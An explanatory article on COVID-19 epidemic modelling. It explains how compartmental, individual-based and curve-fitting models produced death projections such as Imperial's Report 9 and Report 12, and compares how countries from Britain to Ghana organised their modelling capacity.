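# Public-health modelling capacity and the use of imported epidemic models during COVID-19

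## Epidemic models and what it means to import one

An epidemic model is a set of equations, or a computer simulation, that describes how an infection spreads through a population. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used such models to estimate how many people would die, how many hospital beds they would need, and how much closing schools or ordering people to stay at home would change either number. A country's modelling capacity consists of the people, data, software, money and working link to decision-makers that it needs to produce and use its own models. In early 2020 many governments had little of this capacity and turned to outside models, built by university groups at home or by institutes abroad such as Imperial College London and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington.

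In March 2020 governments had to choose measures before they had good data. Britain had mostly tested sick travellers. Neil Ferguson, the head of Imperial's COVID-19 team, told the country's public inquiry that surveillance was "far from adequate" before 16 March (*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, 2023). Waiting for better figures was risky because people reach hospital a week or more after they catch the virus. By 20 March intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days. SPI-M-O, the panel of modellers advising the British government, judged it very likely that London would run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even if ministers acted that same day (*Consensus view on Covid-19*, 2020). Any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect admissions.

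### Three families of model

A compartmental model divides the population into groups and tracks the flows between them. William Kermack, a chemist, and Anderson McKendrick, a military doctor, published the classic version in 1927, and most COVID-19 models still have it at their root, as Sinha (2022), in *Modeling-informed policy, policy evaluated by modeling*, points out. Let s, i and r be the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected and recovered. Then:

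ds/dt = −βsi,  di/dt = βsi − γi,  dr/dt = γi

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the daily recovery rate, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The equations assume a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so new infections appear at the rate βsi. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and no control measures are in place. The infected share grows only while R0 × s is above 1.

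For COVID-19, modellers added a compartment for people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on (E for exposed, hence "SEIR"), added others for hospital and intensive care, and divided the population by age. Such a model needs R0, the usual time between one infection and the next, the country's age structure, a survey of who meets whom, and the risk of hospitalisation and death at each age. It runs quickly, so a team can refit it every week. But it does not represent households or workplaces, and nearly every control measure has to be modelled as a cut in contacts.

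An individual-based simulation tracks each simulated person separately. Imperial's, later named CovidSim, started as a model of pandemic influenza. It divides a map into one-kilometre squares, fills them with simulated people using census data, and assigns each person to a household and, where applicable, a school, university or workplace. The virus spreads within those places and at random in the wider community. A modeller can close the schools in such a simulation and raise the pupils' contacts at home to compensate, which a basic compartmental model cannot do. However, the simulation needs more inputs (household sizes, class sizes, workplaces, commuting distances) and a lot of computing time. Individual-based models are also often difficult or impossible to fit to data, according to *Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic*.

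A curve-fitting model leaves transmission out altogether. IHME released its first COVID-19 model, which was of this kind, on 26 March 2020. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the cumulative deaths in each place. *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey*, whose authors borrowed the approach, gives a formula that amounts to this:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(a(t − m))]

D(t) is the number of deaths up to day t, p the eventual total, m the day of the peak, a the steepness of the rise, and erf the error function, which is the running total of a bell curve. The only essential input is a series of death counts. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* recounts the IHME team's objection that compartmental models with random mixing projected millions of American deaths and left out how people and governments would react. But the bell curve also makes a strong assumption,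 that daily deaths fall exactly as fast as they rose. The formula has no term for contacts or immunity, so on its own it cannot be used to estimate the effect of reopening schools. *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control* accordingly recommends curve-fitting for short-term trajectories and transmission models for major changes of policy. IHME moved to a hybrid with an SEIR model after about a month.

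### From two numbers to half a million deaths

Besides R0, the early death projections depended on the infection fatality ratio (IFR), the share of all infected people who die. The IFR is much harder to estimate than the death rate among confirmed cases, because mild infections go uncounted. Ferguson describes how his team estimated it using evacuation flights. Between 29 January and 8 February 2020, twelve flights took foreign citizens home from Wuhan, and the receiving countries tested every passenger, with or without symptoms. The results suggested that about 1% of Wuhan's population carried the virus at the peak, which meant the official count had caught only about one infection in 19. The team used this to scale down a fatality rate of 18% among Chinese cases to an IFR of 0.8–0.9%, which it refined to 0.7% by early March. Adjusting for Britain's older population raised the estimate to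 0.9%, with an uncertainty range of 0.4% to 1.4%.

A death toll then takes one more step, and it follows from the SIR equations. Dividing the first by the third gives ds/dr = −R0 s. If almost everyone starts out susceptible, the solution is s = exp(−R0 r). At the end of the epidemic nobody is infected any more, so r equals z, the share of people who ever caught the virus, and s equals 1 − z. Therefore:

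z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

This is the final-size equation. Since z appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value for z, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. With R0 = 2.4, a guess of 0.9 gives 0.885, which in turn gives 0.880, and the sequence settles at about 0.88. Zero is also a solution, for the case where the virus never arrives. When R0 is above 1, there is exactly one other solution, as *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* (2023) sets out for a more general form of the equation. Infections start to decline earlier, once 58% of people have had the virus, but those still infected at that point go on infecting others.

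The United Kingdom has about 67 million people. If 88% of them catch the virus and 0.9% of those die, about 530,000 people die.

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published the results of the large Imperial simulation in *Report 9*. They assumed an R0 of 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They used an IFR of 0.9%. They projected that, with no control measures and no change in behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

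| R0 | Share infected, by the formula | Deaths by the formula (UK) | Deaths in the simulation (Great Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 80% | 480,000 | 410,000 |
| 2.2 | 84% | 510,000 | 460,000 |
| 2.4 | 88% | 530,000 | 510,000 |
| 2.6 | 90% | 550,000 | 550,000 |

The match is close, but partly by luck. Great Britain, which excludes Northern Ireland, has about 65 million people, and infecting 81% of them at an IFR of 0.9% would cause only about 475,000 deaths. Rounding in the IFR and the ages of the people infected in the simulation probably explain the rest. The gap between 81% and 88% may arise because a structured population tends to have a smaller epidemic than a well-mixed one. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves this for one kind of structure, showing that among populations with the same average susceptibility, the final size is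 largest when everybody is equally susceptible. Intuitively, the most susceptible people catch the virus early, and those who remain are harder to infect. Households and distance are different kinds of structure, so the theorem makes the gap plausible but doesn't fully explain it.

The formula's answer depends much more on the IFR than on R0. Moving R0 across Imperial's range changes the answer by about 70,000 deaths, while moving the IFR from 0.4% to 1.4% raises it from about 235,000 to about 825,000. Ferguson told the inquiry that any of the British groups' models would have had 80% or more of the population infected for an R0 of 2.5 or higher, and that a simpler compartmental model combined with final-size calculations later gave almost identical results for the UK. The half-million figure could therefore have been calculated from an R0 and an IFR, without simulating every household in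 Britain.

The simulation added estimates of timing, hospital demand and the effect of particular measures. Ferguson and colleagues projected that daily deaths would peak after about three months, that intensive care would be full as early as the second week of April, and that peak demand would be more than 30 times the supply of beds. They then tested packages of measures lasting three months. Closing schools and universities alone cut total deaths by about 2%, while isolating cases and quarantining their households cut them by 31%. Adding early social distancing by the whole population reduced the cut to 13%, because distancing left most people susceptible and the virus came back when the distancing ended. The best temporary package combined isolation and quarantine with social distancing by the over-70s only. It halved deaths, but about 250,000 people would still have died, and peak demand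 for intensive care would still have been eight times the most that hospitals could provide.

These results depend on guesses about behaviour, such as that 70% of households with a case would comply with isolation and half with quarantine. Ferguson concedes that with more time the team would have tried a wider range of assumptions. He defends the main conclusion on the grounds that projected admissions and deaths are proportional to the assumed severity, so exceeding hospital capacity eightfold leaves a lot of room for error. He estimates that hospitals would still have been overwhelmed at an infection fatality rate of 0.3% or even lower.

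### Scenarios, forecasts and checks

The 510,000 deaths were a scenario projection, which describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. A forecast describes what is expected to happen, so anyone can later score it against the outcome. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) calls scenario projections conditional and forecasts unconditional. The 510,000 figure assumed no control measures and no change in behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues themselves called unlikely. Britain locked down a week later, so its death toll can neither confirm nor refute the figure. Officials found the difference between projections and forecasts hard to get across. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of a British official review updated in January 2023, includes "Modelling is not forecasting" in its advice to future chief scientists. That goes too far,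 since some modelling is forecasting, including IHME's curves. Runge and colleagues add that a set of scenarios can become a forecast if it covers the main uncertainties and somebody assigns each scenario a probability.

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits observed data. The Imperial team calibrated the start of its simulated British epidemic to the 20 deaths recorded by 14 March. There had been more infections than those deaths suggested, and the real epidemic was further along than the simulated one. The starting date hardly affects the projected total, but it does affect the projected timing. Ferguson notes that by 22 March, intensive care admissions had already passed the highest threshold at which the team had simulated introducing suppression measures.

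Verification is checking that the software computes what its authors intended. One way is to simplify a complicated model until somebody can work out the answer independently. For example, CovidSim without its households, schools and workplaces should behave much like an ordinary SEIR model. Validation is checking a model's output against real data that were not used to build it, and it is needed because a program can pass every verification test and still be wrong about the world. Validation is harder than verification because every epidemic is different and some parameters always need fitting again. Ferguson uses "validation" more loosely, to include how well a model fits the data used to calibrate it. Under time pressure, the British panel relied mainly on comparing models from different groups, nearly always three or more. Comparison helps catch coding errors and odd choices of structure,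 but it is much less likely to reveal errors in severity estimates if all the groups take them from the same Chinese data.

### Four degrees of import

A government imports an epidemic model when it uses the results, parameters or code of a model built in or for another country. The amount it borrows can vary widely.

The most limited form of importing a model is to reuse its published numbers. Ferguson and colleagues ran their simulation for only two countries but encouraged this kind of reuse by describing the results as "equally applicable to most high-income countries". Reusing numbers this way can mislead even between the two countries they modelled. Scaling the British toll up to the American population of about 330 million gives 2.6 million deaths, but the simulation gave 2.2 million with the same share infected, because Americans are younger on average. Imperial College London's *Modelling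 the COVID-19 pandemic to underpin national and international policy* reports that the university soon produced estimates for every country at the request of the World Health Organization (WHO), and that UN agencies, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund used them in early planning. The university submitted this account to a national assessment of research impact, so it had a strong incentive to stress its influence.

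A government can also import parameters for its own model. British modellers did this, taking R0 from Wuhan and the IFR from Chinese cases, with a correction for age. Sometimes no correction is available. When the Omicron variant appeared in South Africa in November 2021, it seemed milder, but South Africa had a younger population than the UK and a different history of infection and vaccination. *Chapter 5* records that it was impossible to tell whether Omicron would also be milder in the UK.

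Importing code means running somebody else's software on local data. EpiEstim, an Imperial program that estimates the current reproduction number, needs only a daily count of cases and the typical gap between the symptoms of one case and the next, and public health institutes in many countries used it. CovidSim is far more demanding to use. The team opened the code in April 2020, and *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, supplies the files for reproducing the published tables. Adopting another group's idea can be mistaken for importing its code. A group at Uppsala University modelled Swedish policy with an individual-based simulation, which Ferguson told the inquiry contained neither Imperial's code nor its parameter files. The Turkish projection that followed IHME's method is a similar case.

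The fullest form of importing a model is a continuing service, in which the foreign team keeps running the model and sends the government the results. New York State announced a research partnership with Imperial in May 2020. Imperial also began fitting a compartmental model that month to data from all low- and middle-income countries, updating it at least weekly and publishing the output on a public website. A service requires the least work from a government's own staff but leaves them least able to change an assumption they think is wrong.

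Importing a model is different from using one built outside government. The Imperial simulation came from outside the British government, but it was domestic. On 1 March 2020 the Imperial team hosted health service leaders to agree how many patients would need a bed, and from 5 March it had a contract for access to national surveillance data. But the team had no place inside government decision-making. Ferguson never met a minister during the pandemic, and planners agreed in principle to use figures based on his team's work about three weeks after its first IFR estimate on 10 February. According to *Chapter 5*, Denmark, the Netherlands and Australia instead brought modelling expertise into government.

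Modelling a country from a distance creates a separate problem, which hiring the modellers as civil servants would not solve. Imperial's model for low- and middle-income countries, called squire, was fitted only to each country's reported COVID-19 deaths, while the team's model for England also used hospital admissions, infection surveys and antibody tests. Where a country missed most of its COVID-19 deaths, squire underestimated the size of the epidemic. The team later fitted the model to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, but the reliability of this method depends on how completely a country registers deaths.

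## What modelling capacity governments had in early 2020

In the countries that researchers have studied, modelling capacity was usually partial when the pandemic began. A government might have capable mathematicians but no data, or a finished model but nobody in the ministry who could interpret it. Money can pay for every part of this capacity, including training officials to understand the results, but most parts take years to build.

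### What fails when a part is missing

For *Epidemiological modelling for public health decision making in sub-Saharan Africa* (2022), Silal, Bardsley and colleagues interviewed a Kenyan modeller whose team was too short-staffed to answer many questions in time and eventually had to ask the University of Warwick in Britain for help. Some agencies in rich countries also had few modellers. According to *Infectious Disease Modeling* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, one person did most of the Zika modelling at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during the 2015–16 outbreak, with one to three interns or fellows, until colleagues from other parts of the agency joined in.

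A health agency without its own modellers can't check or adapt an outside model. In *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* (2024), Ogden, Acheson and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping modellers on staff. Several of them work for Canada's public health agency, so they are arguing for jobs like their own, but I think few people would dispute the point.

 

Data problems often arose from who held the data. In South Africa, laboratory results, hospital records and deaths were kept in unlinked systems. Modellers there told Silal and colleagues that an institution released its data more readily to researchers it already knew, which made access harder for younger researchers. The country also had no data on who meets whom, so anyone building an age-structured model had to take contact rates from elsewhere. Canada could not link case, hospital and genomic data across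 its provinces and territories, and Ogden and colleagues still listed this as unresolved in 2024.

Because Australia had tested code ready, it could model COVID-19 some weeks earlier and in much more detail than New Zealand. McCaw and Plank, who each helped lead the modelling in one of these countries, describe both in *The role of the mathematical sciences in supporting the COVID-19 response* (2023). Australia had about 15 years of pandemic preparedness modelling behind it. By the first week of February 2020, its modellers had extended an older method into an SEIR model that covered quarantine of contacts and spread before symptoms. They also adapted a forecasting program for seasonal influenza, and by mid-2020 a consortium was producing weekly forecasts a month ahead. New Zealand's first projections came in March from a research centre for complex systems, whose staff used simple SEIR models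 and represented control measures crudely. These models still showed that thousands of people could die, and they helped inform the decisions to close the border and lock down.

Governments can reuse old model code only if someone can run it again. GAO reviewed ten federal models of Ebola, Zika and pandemic influenza, and for four of them the CDC had not supplied everything another scientist would need to reproduce the results.

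Officials who don't understand models tend to use them to answer the wrong questions. McCaw and Plank met some who expected models to foretell the future and others who dismissed any model as just a set of assumptions. Britain had some of the most experienced modellers in the world, yet Graham Medley, the academic chair of SPI-M-O, thinks the biggest problem of the first months was an "apparent lack of appreciation that pandemics are dynamic". In *A consensus of evidence* (2022), he complains that a chart in the government's May 2020 strategy gave the impression that the March measures had stopped the epidemic, when further waves were inevitable. In Kenya, an interviewee at the health ministry counted only three experts who could use modelling evidence to make decisions.

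Modellers and officials can easily lose contact between epidemics. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, Canadian modellers formed a network, later called Pan-InfORM, that supported decisions during the 2009 influenza pandemic. It worked with public health agencies up to 2018 but had lost its links with most of them by the time COVID-19 arrived, and Canada had to set up new groups during the emergency. Without good communication, modellers also have to guess what the government is considering. Medley recalls that one British team "had to essentially guess what policy might be" because officials were reluctant to discuss their options openly.

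### Thirteen modelling systems

In *How does policy modelling work in practice?*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) compared how 12 countries and Hong Kong organised their modelling during the pandemic. They chose places that differed in region, income, population, severity of the epidemic and previous experience of modelling. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they recruited 27 people, and they interviewed each for about an hour. Fifteen were academic modellers and twelve were scientific advisers or officials, including chief scientific advisers and heads of health agencies. In eight of the thirteen places, they interviewed both modellers and people who used the results.

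Researchers sorted national modelling into four types of infrastructure. Some countries had one team. Some had several small teams that divided the questions and worked as one. Others had several teams with several models, led by a committee of modellers, so that two groups could tackle the same question and compare answers. In the last type, teams worked in isolation and sent their results to the government, where non-modellers combined them. The researchers also graded how closely each government was involved, from medium to "embedded", meaning the main team sat inside government.

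The table lists these findings alongside each country's rank in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which assessed how well prepared countries were for an outbreak.

| Country | 2019 rank | Modelling infrastructure | Government involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2 | Several teams and models | High |
| Australia | 4 | One team for scenarios, several for forecasts | High |
| Canada | 5 | Several teams and models | Embedded |
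| South Korea | 9 | Isolated teams | Medium |
| France | 11 | One team, later several | Medium |
| Japan | 21 | One team | Very high |
| South Africa | 34 | Small teams working as one | High |
| New Zealand | 35 | Several teams and models | Very high |
| Peru | 49 | One team | Embedded |
| Hong Kong | 51 (China's rank) | One team | High |
| Kenya | 55 | Several teams and models | High |
| Uganda | 63 | Isolated teams | Medium |
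| Colombia | 65 | Several teams and models | Embedded |

(The text of the paper counts only two embedded systems, but its own table lists three, and three is the number that brings the total to thirteen.)

South Korea had no dedicated infectious-disease modelling teams at the start of the pandemic. Its mathematics and public health groups had some modelling expertise but did not discuss their findings with one another, and an infectious-disease specialist had to explain their results to the government. Uganda's modellers were also isolated, although two sat on official advisory committees. In both countries, modellers struggled to find support or colleagues in their field. South Africa's teams cooperated, but there were too few to run two models on the same question, so they could not cross-check results as the British groups did.

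Japan had no government modelling team, so it brought academics, led by researchers from Kyoto University, into the health ministry during the first wave. Peru had a modelling unit inside its disease control centre. In Canada and Colombia, a government team led the work and universities contributed, regularly in Canada and occasionally in Colombia.

Four types of infrastructure and four levels of involvement make sixteen possible combinations. By comparing the interviews, Hadley and colleagues reduced these to five categories of modelling-policy system:

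- small modelling capacity, probably with close links to government, as in Hong Kong
- large capacity with close links to government, as in Kenya
- isolated teams whose results non-modellers combine, as in South Korea
- large capacity led by a government team, as in Canada
- a single government team, as in Peru

People in the same category described more similar experiences than people from the same region or from countries of similar income. The researchers found no best system, though they suspect that isolated teams are ineffective. They interviewed about two people per country, three or four years after the events, so one person's good or bad relations with a ministry could change a country's category. The classification also covers the whole pandemic, so it tends to overstate the capacity a country had in early 2020. France, for instance, began with a single team.

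Britain already had a modelling committee before the pandemic. The Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling (SPI-M) had met over swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. It held its first meeting on COVID-19 on 27 January 2020, five days after SAGE, the government's emergency science committee, first discussed the virus, according to *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*. The government then put the group on an operational footing, renaming it SPI-M-O (O for "operational"), and it grew to around 50 modellers.

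Britain initially had less modelling capacity than the committee's history suggests. *Chapter 5* describes how larger university groups could quickly switch staff to COVID-19 while smaller ones could not, which made it hard to check one group's results against the others'. The committee's leadership also changed during the first wave. Angela McLean told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that she became the government's co-chair on 27 March, four days after the lockdown began.

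### Whether the preparedness ranking predicted modelling capacity

The ranking was a poor guide to governments' modelling capacity. Colombia ranked last of the thirteen countries but had a government modelling team and several models, while South Korea ranked fourth and had no dedicated modelling team.

One way to test the ranking is to pair every country that had several teams and models with every country that did not, and count how often the first ranks higher. If Australia and France count as having several teams, this happens in 27 of 42 pairs (64%), compared with about 50% for a ranking unrelated to modelling capacity. But both countries started with one team, and counting them that way, which is fairer for early 2020, gives 19 of 40 pairs, or just under half. Thirteen deliberately varied countries can't settle whether the ranking predicted modelling capacity, and having several models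 is only one part of that capacity. The index also measured preparedness as a whole, so a high rank did not necessarily mean good modelling.

The United States, which the index ranked first in the world, was not in the study. Its universities had plenty of modelling expertise, and its federal agencies had some. The CDC told GAO that, as of October 2018, about 70 staff across four of its centres took part in modelling studies, some of them part-time. The federal office for emergency preparedness had a separate unit of about nine people. State and local health departments had to make many of the decisions but had minimal modelling capacity, as *Fostering public health and academic partnerships* recounts from California's experience. The CDC did not have a dedicated forecasting centre until late 2021.

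### Three countries in sub-Saharan Africa

Silal and colleagues looked more closely at South Africa, Kenya and Ghana in a strategic plan for the consultancy Oxford Policy Management. They interviewed modellers, officials and funders, and found a shortage of trained people, slow access to data and officials who struggled to interpret results, though to very different degrees. The British foreign ministry paid for both the plan and the Ghanaian modelling project it describes, so the plan's account of the ministry's role in that project deserves some caution.

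South Africa had the strongest modelling capacity. At the height of its HIV crisis, the government had rejected modelling that contradicted its policy, but by 2016 it was using models to decide how to spend its HIV budget. Three established university units, two in Cape Town and one at Stellenbosch, could therefore help form a national COVID-19 consortium in March 2020. Modellers still described the system as fragile. No university offered a degree focused on disease modelling, there were few jobs for disease modellers, and many good students left for better pay in the private sector. Projections that reached national ministers did not always reach the provinces.

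Hadley and colleagues count Kenya among the countries with large capacity, but everyone Silal and colleagues interviewed there thought capacity was insufficient. Both can be right, because a country can have several teams on paper while a handful of people do most of the work. Kenyan researchers had modelled malaria for over 20 years, mostly with foreign money, but an interviewee at the Kenya Medical Research Institute described nearly all the modelling teams as "just starting out".

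Ghana had no established channel between modellers and the government. The government closed the borders and locked down the two largest cities in March 2020, apparently following other countries, and it is unclear whether it had any local evidence. It asked the national academy of arts and sciences for early modelling, but nobody published the results. In July the British foreign ministry funded a larger project. The health ministry, the Ghana Health Service and the University of Ghana all wanted to lead it, and work could not start until they agreed on who would. The health service was then wary of giving its data to academics, who might publish it and take the credit. The reports took nearly a year, and by then vaccination had begun and the lockdown was over.

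The project used a ready-made model from the COVID-19 International Modelling (CoMo) Consortium, a network of national teams in about 50 countries. This saved the Ghanaians the work of writing their own code, but arguments over leadership and data, which no foreign model could have resolved, delayed the project.

*Schools of public health as a cornerstone for pandemic preparedness and response* is more favourable, reporting that universities in Ghana, Uganda, South Africa and Kenya supplied policymakers with critical modelling. The universities did produce the modelling, but that does not show it arrived in time to matter, and officials said the Ghanaian project's work did not.

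### How many governments depended on imported models

Nobody can answer this from the studies above, because they left out the countries most likely to have depended on imported models. Hadley and colleagues excluded any country where modelling had little or no use in national decisions. *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, a companion paper from the same interviews, confirms this and reports that they also excluded countries with fewer than five million people. Silal and colleagues picked countries with some experience of using models. Neither study would include a small country with no modellers whose health minister read the Imperial projections online.

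Most of the countries that researchers studied had a local modelling team, so the common claim that governments relied on imported models is true only of some countries, and often only for some months. Kenya sought help from the University of Warwick when its own modellers could not keep up. New Zealand had its own models from March 2020, but it took its contact rates from pre-pandemic surveys of Europeans and later drew on Warwick's work to model vaccination.

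## How a model built in one country is applied to another

To apply an epidemic model to a new country, modellers keep the equations and replace the inputs, using local data where they have them and another country's where they don't. Imperial used this method to project the epidemic in 202 countries in *The Global Impact of COVID-19 and Strategies for Mitigation and Suppression* (Walker, Whittaker and colleagues, 2020), published on 26 March 2020 and usually called Report 12, from its number in Imperial's COVID-19 series. The report estimated that with no control measures and no change in behaviour, the virus would infect 7.0 billion people that year and kill 40 million. A revised version about low- and middle-income countries, Walker (2020), appeared in *Science* that June.

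The summary of Report 12 warned that its estimates of deaths and hospital demand were based on "data from China and high-income countries", and that the pattern would probably differ in poor countries.

### The speed of the epidemic

Report 12 used two compartmental models, an SIR model for the final number of infections and an SEIR model for their timing and the demand for beds. The equations apply wherever people catch a virus from one another, but R0 has to come from data, and in March 2020 most countries had too few cases to estimate it. The report therefore based R0 on data from Europe, where deaths were doubling every three days, and assumed a value of 3.0 for every country, with a range of 2.4 to 3.3.

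The doubling time and the R0 don't quite fit together. In an SEIR model like this one, with two exposed compartments in a row,

R0 = (1 + gL/2)² × (1 + gD)

where g is the daily growth rate, L the average time from infection to becoming infectious, and D the average infectious period. Deaths that double every three days grow at g = 0.231. With the team's values of 4.58 days for L and 2.09 days for D, R0 comes out at about 3.5. The *Science* version has the corrected pairing, with an R0 of 3.5 for a three-day doubling time and 3.0 for three and a half days.

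The difference between an R0 of 3.0 and one of 3.5 hardly changes the death toll. By the final-size equation, 94% of a well-mixed population catches the virus at 3.0 and 97% at 3.5. The difference matters more for hospitals, because a faster epidemic has a higher peak. Similarly, if Europe's R0 was too high for a country, the modelled epidemic there was slightly too large and much too fast.

### Ages and contacts

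Age structure was the only input that was specific to every country. The team took it from United Nations population estimates, which are probably the most reliable data the team used. Since most deaths are among old people, an error in the number of old people changes the projected deaths almost proportionally.

Next the model needs a contact matrix, a table of how many people of each age a person of a given age meets in a day. Researchers usually get one by asking people to keep a diary of their contacts. They then adjust the answers so that the meetings children report with grandparents match the meetings grandparents report with children. With a contact matrix, the final-size equation becomes a set of equations, one for each age group i:

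zᵢ = 1 − exp(−q(cᵢ₁z₁ + cᵢ₂z₂ + …))

Here zᵢ is the share of group i that ever catches the virus, cᵢⱼ is the number of people in group j whom a person in group i meets per day, and q converts contacts into infections. The modeller sets q so that the contact matrix produces the chosen R0. If a survey counts twice as many contacts at every age, q halves and the result stays the same. An error in the matrix therefore mainly puts infections in the wrong age groups, without changing their total much.

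Walker and colleagues found usable surveys from only 18 countries, ten of them rich. Countries without a survey got somebody else's:

| Countries | Survey they received |
|---|---|
| United States and Canada | United Kingdom |
| Rest of Europe, Central Asia and other advanced economies | Netherlands |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Peru (highlands) |
| South Asia | India (a rural population) |
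| East Asia | China (Shanghai) |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, except South Africa | Zimbabwe (one province) |
| South Africa | China (Shanghai) |
| Middle East and North Africa | China for richer countries, Zimbabwe for poorer ones |

The team used contact data from Shanghai to model South Africa, even though it had a survey from a South African township. In the western European surveys, people have far fewer contacts as they get older, while in the surveys from the poorest countries the number hardly falls. Using a European contact matrix for a country where grandparents live with their families would therefore underestimate infections among old people and the total number of deaths. Using a Zimbabwean matrix for a country where old people live apart would overestimate both.

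Another way to fill the gap is to build a synthetic matrix. Prem, Cook and Jit (2017), in *Projecting social contact matrices in 152 countries using contact surveys*, started from diaries in eight European countries and used demographic data to project them to 144 others. An update, *Projecting contact matrices in 177 geographical regions*, added newer data on households, schools and workplaces. The synthetic matrices reproduced the main features of surveys not used to build them. The journal republished the update in September 2024 because the original version contained coding errors, but fixing them did not change the results substantially (Prem, van Zandvoort and colleagues, 2024, *Correction*).

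Matrices also go out of date when people change their behaviour. *Mobility-driven synthetic contact matrices as a scalable solution*, published in January 2026, compares surveys taken during the pandemic with synthetic matrices that follow people's changing behaviour. In the first lockdown, the surveys found 3.6 contacts a day and the synthetic matrices gave 3.4. After that, the surveys found nearly twice as many contacts on average as the synthetic matrices. A model calibrated during lockdown and then run on the synthetic numbers would probably underestimate how fast the virus spread once people started meeting again.

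Because South Africa lacked contact data, its own modellers inferred changes in contact from estimates of the reproduction number and from Google's data on people's movements (Silal, Pulliam and colleagues, 2023, *The National COVID-19 Epi Model (NCEM)*).

### Severity, hospital beds and other illness

Report 12 took the risk of death at each age from *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), a study by Verity, Okell and colleagues in the same Imperial group. They estimated an overall infection fatality ratio (IFR) of 0.66% for China, with an uncertainty range of 0.39% to 1.33%. The IFR rose from almost zero in children to 7.8% in people aged 80 and over, and they wrote that the figures by age "can be applied to any demography". That claim relied on strong assumptions and little data. They assumed that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus and that,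 outside Wuhan, officials had found every case among people in their fifties. If officials missed many of those cases, the true IFR was lower. They estimated total infections from evacuation flights out of Wuhan, and the published analysis used six flights, on which six of 689 passengers tested positive.

Verity and colleagues checked their estimates against the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship on which everybody was tested. They expected 2.8% of the infected to have died by 25 March, but only 1.4% had, with an uncertainty range of 0.7% to 2.6%. They suggest that the flight tests may have missed mild infections, or that the passengers had unusually good care.

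Report 12 gives a range of 35 to 42 million deaths worldwide, which reflects only different values of R0. Scaling the risk at every age in proportion to the uncertainty in the Chinese IFR would give a range of roughly 24 to 80 million.

The Chinese figures also depend on the care available in Chinese hospitals. The World Bank had counts of hospital beds for 201 countries, but many were out of date. The team therefore trained a statistical model to predict current numbers from data such as maternal mortality, access to electricity and pupil–teacher ratios. The team had 57 data points for intensive care. In a scenario with social distancing but no full suppression, peak demand for critical care was 25 times supply in a typical low-income country and 7 times supply in a typical high-income one.

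The projected deaths in Report 12 did not account for shortages of hospital beds. In the model, patients who could not get a bed had the same chance of survival as those who could, so it underestimated deaths wherever hospitals filled up. Walker and colleagues pointed this out and expected the true toll in poor countries to be substantially higher.

For the *Science* version, the team asked clinicians what would happen to patients without proper care. The clinicians expected 90–100% of patients who needed a ventilator to die without one, whereas about 52% of ventilated patients in Britain died. For severe pneumonia, the team assumed that 20–30% would die with limited oxygen and 60% with none. In a typical low-income country under social distancing, they estimated 2.1 deaths per 1,000 people if good care were unlimited. Limits on beds raised the estimate to 4.6, and poorer care raised it further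 to 6.5. The last figure has an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 12.3 and depends on doctors' judgement, because nobody yet had good data on COVID-19 patients in such countries.

Report 12 assumed that people everywhere were as healthy as people of the same age in China. HIV, tuberculosis and malnutrition are much more common in poor countries and often affect younger people, but in early 2020 there were no data on whether they made COVID-19 worse. If these conditions did make it worse, the projected deaths were too low.

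Severity estimates taken from other countries can also be too high. Based on international data, South Africa's modellers first assumed that 1.2–1.5% of people with symptoms would become critically ill. After fitting the model to local hospital records, they lowered the estimate to 0.2–0.6%. Part of the drop may be due to patients who never reached a hospital.

### A worked example

This example compares two imaginary populations, each with 100,000 infections spread evenly across the ages. In the older population, 50% of people are under 40, 25% are aged 40 to 59, and 25% are 60 or over. In the younger population, the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%. The fatality ratios with good care are rounded from Verity and colleagues. The ratios with scarce care are invented, with the largest relative increase among the young because Walker expected a lack of oxygen to harm them disproportionately.

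| Age group | IFR, good care | IFR, scarce care | Deaths, older population, good care | Deaths, younger population, good care | Deaths, younger population, scarce care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.03% | 0.15% | 15 | 24 | 120 |
| 40–59 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 100 | 60 | 240 |
| 60 and over | 3.3% | 6.6% | 825 | 165 | 330 |
| **Total** | | | **940** | **249** | **690** |

A younger age structure alone cuts the overall IFR from 0.94% to 0.25%. Scarce care then raises it to 0.69%, which reverses almost two-thirds of that reduction.

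The regional totals in Report 12 show the same effect of age. The team projected 7.3 million deaths among 802 million infections in Europe and Central Asia, an IFR of 0.91%. For sub-Saharan Africa it projected 2.5 million deaths among 1.04 billion infections, an IFR of 0.24%. The team applied the same age-specific fatality ratios to both regions, so the whole gap comes from differences in age structure and contact patterns.

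How much people mix can also have a large effect on deaths. Suppose 90% of people in the older population, young and old, would catch the virus. If old people avoid company and only 60% of them catch it, deaths fall by 29%.

### The date of arrival and the scenarios

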